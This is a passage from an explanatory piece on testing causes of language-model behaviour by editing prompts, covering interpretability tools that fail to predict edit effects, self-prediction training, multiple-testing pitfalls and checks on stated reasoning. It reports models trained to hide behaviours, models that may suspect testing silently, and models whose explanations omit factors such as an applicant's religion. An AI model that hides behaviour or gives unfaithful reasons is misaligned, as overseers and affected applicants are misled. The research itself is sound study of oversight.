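The parameter names evidently mislead Gemma, mostly when both suggest the limits of a range. The edits also rule out the surrounding script as the cause. A search for the smallest change could have stopped after renaming one parameter and missed both findings.

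An investigation costs about one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help us predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues used this criterion to test three tools that read a model's activations. An *activation oracle* answers questions about the activations, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes them in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks them down into labelled features.

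They gave a predictor model a conversation and a claim that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims came from edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and the false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could consult one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

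| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini worse. The results were similar for a second model under study, and more tool calls made no difference.

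The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated this link for only 3 of 479 claims about edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. For example, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

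Karvonen and colleagues note several limits of this result. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment itself. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the best possible score is unknown. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide an unusual behaviour, where the tools could detect concepts that were out of place in the conversation.

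The behaviours in CHIVE are also mostly simple, and anyone can check their causes by editing the prompt. Developers tend to use these tools where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable for learning about a model's internal states, but they treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

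### Can models learn to predict their own responses?

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both improved substantially and did about as well as Opus 4.8.

They then tried a test that the training had not covered. Researchers often study what influences a model by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and comparing the answers with and without it. In this test, the models were given their own answers to hinted questions and asked whether removing the hint would change them. In the table, the first figure in each cell is how often the models answered yes when the hint had changed the answer, and the second is how often they did so when it had not.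 An ideal predictor would score 100% and 0%.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| 8B, exam questions | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| 397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| 397B, exam questions | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

The training helped in every row, though the larger model still missed most of the cases where a hint had mattered.

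The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. When the team trained the small Qwen model and a Llama model on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

### Searching and testing on the same inputs

Anyone who tries enough attributes will find one that seems to matter. If 20 attributes have no effect and we test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The largest estimated effect is also likely to be partly due to luck.

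Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that if researchers define an attribute after looking at the responses, different responses might have led them to define it differently, so the question they are answering depends on the sample. They recommend splitting the data, using one part to find and define the attribute and the other to estimate its effect. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, recommend the same split when a language model proposes how two groups of texts differ, and add that people should check whether the texts really differ in that way.

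In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a similar separation to look for biases in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model proposed attributes after reading 30 inputs per task, without seeing any decisions. The team then tested the attributes on between 766 and 2,500 inputs, using one version of each input that emphasised the attribute and one that removed it. They counted how many decisions flipped in each direction. The two counts should be about equal if the attribute has no average effect. They divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes to account for testing several at once.

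The search found effects that earlier hand-designed tests had missed. For a software job with no language requirement, QwQ-32B chose applicants 4 percentage points more often when their Spanish was better. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally. A judge model had discarded 42% of the proposed attributes because of side effects from the edits, but the remaining edits may still have had some.

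Running the same prompt more times doesn't show whether an effect holds for other inputs. With 30 responses per version, chance will rarely produce a change of 50 percentage points, so CHIVE's large effects are probably real for the prompts tested. A second agent also redid each edit from a description, and about 90% of the claims held up. But neither result shows how often parameter names mislead Gemma in general. That would require measuring the average effect of renaming the parameters in other functions with misleading names.

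The same caution applies to He and colleagues, who search for biases in a reward model using 50 pairs of answers. To confirm each proposed bias, they edit the same answers that suggested it, so the bias may not apply to other answers.

Goethals and colleagues tested their findings on 100 new headlines rich in the 20 words that most reliably appeared in explanations of right-leaning articles. OLMo continued 49.8% of these headlines with right-leaning articles, compared with 38.3% of random headlines. This comparison is confounded because headlines that mention Netanyahu or Trump also differ in subject from random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", gives better evidence because it keeps the subject the same. This lowered the share to 31.4%, but they did not check how much replacing other words would have lowered it.

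### Testing a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model names a factor as its reason, we can remove or change that factor and see whether the answer changes.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a case where the small Qwen model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, as we would expect if it chose at random. The show's fame therefore seems to have had little effect, unless being last makes a show less likely to be chosen. Putting an obscure show first would test the stated reason more directly.

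A model's explanation can also omit a factor that affected its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Arcuschin and colleagues found that when religion changed the decision, the model's explanation cited it as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the explanations described the applicant's debts as too high in one and acceptable in the other.

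Planted hints test for the same kind of omission. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen models why they had given an answer, the models mentioned the user's opinion in at most 1% of the cases where that opinion had decided the answer. Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference, so naming a factor is not evidence of its influence either.

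Removing a factor can fail to reveal a real reason for a result if another factor would be enough to produce the same result. In the scoring example with a cut-off of −2.5, a polite answer without typos is accepted, and it would still be accepted if it were rude. If it had typos, however, it would be accepted only because it is polite. To detect the effect of tone, we would also have to test it on answers with typos.
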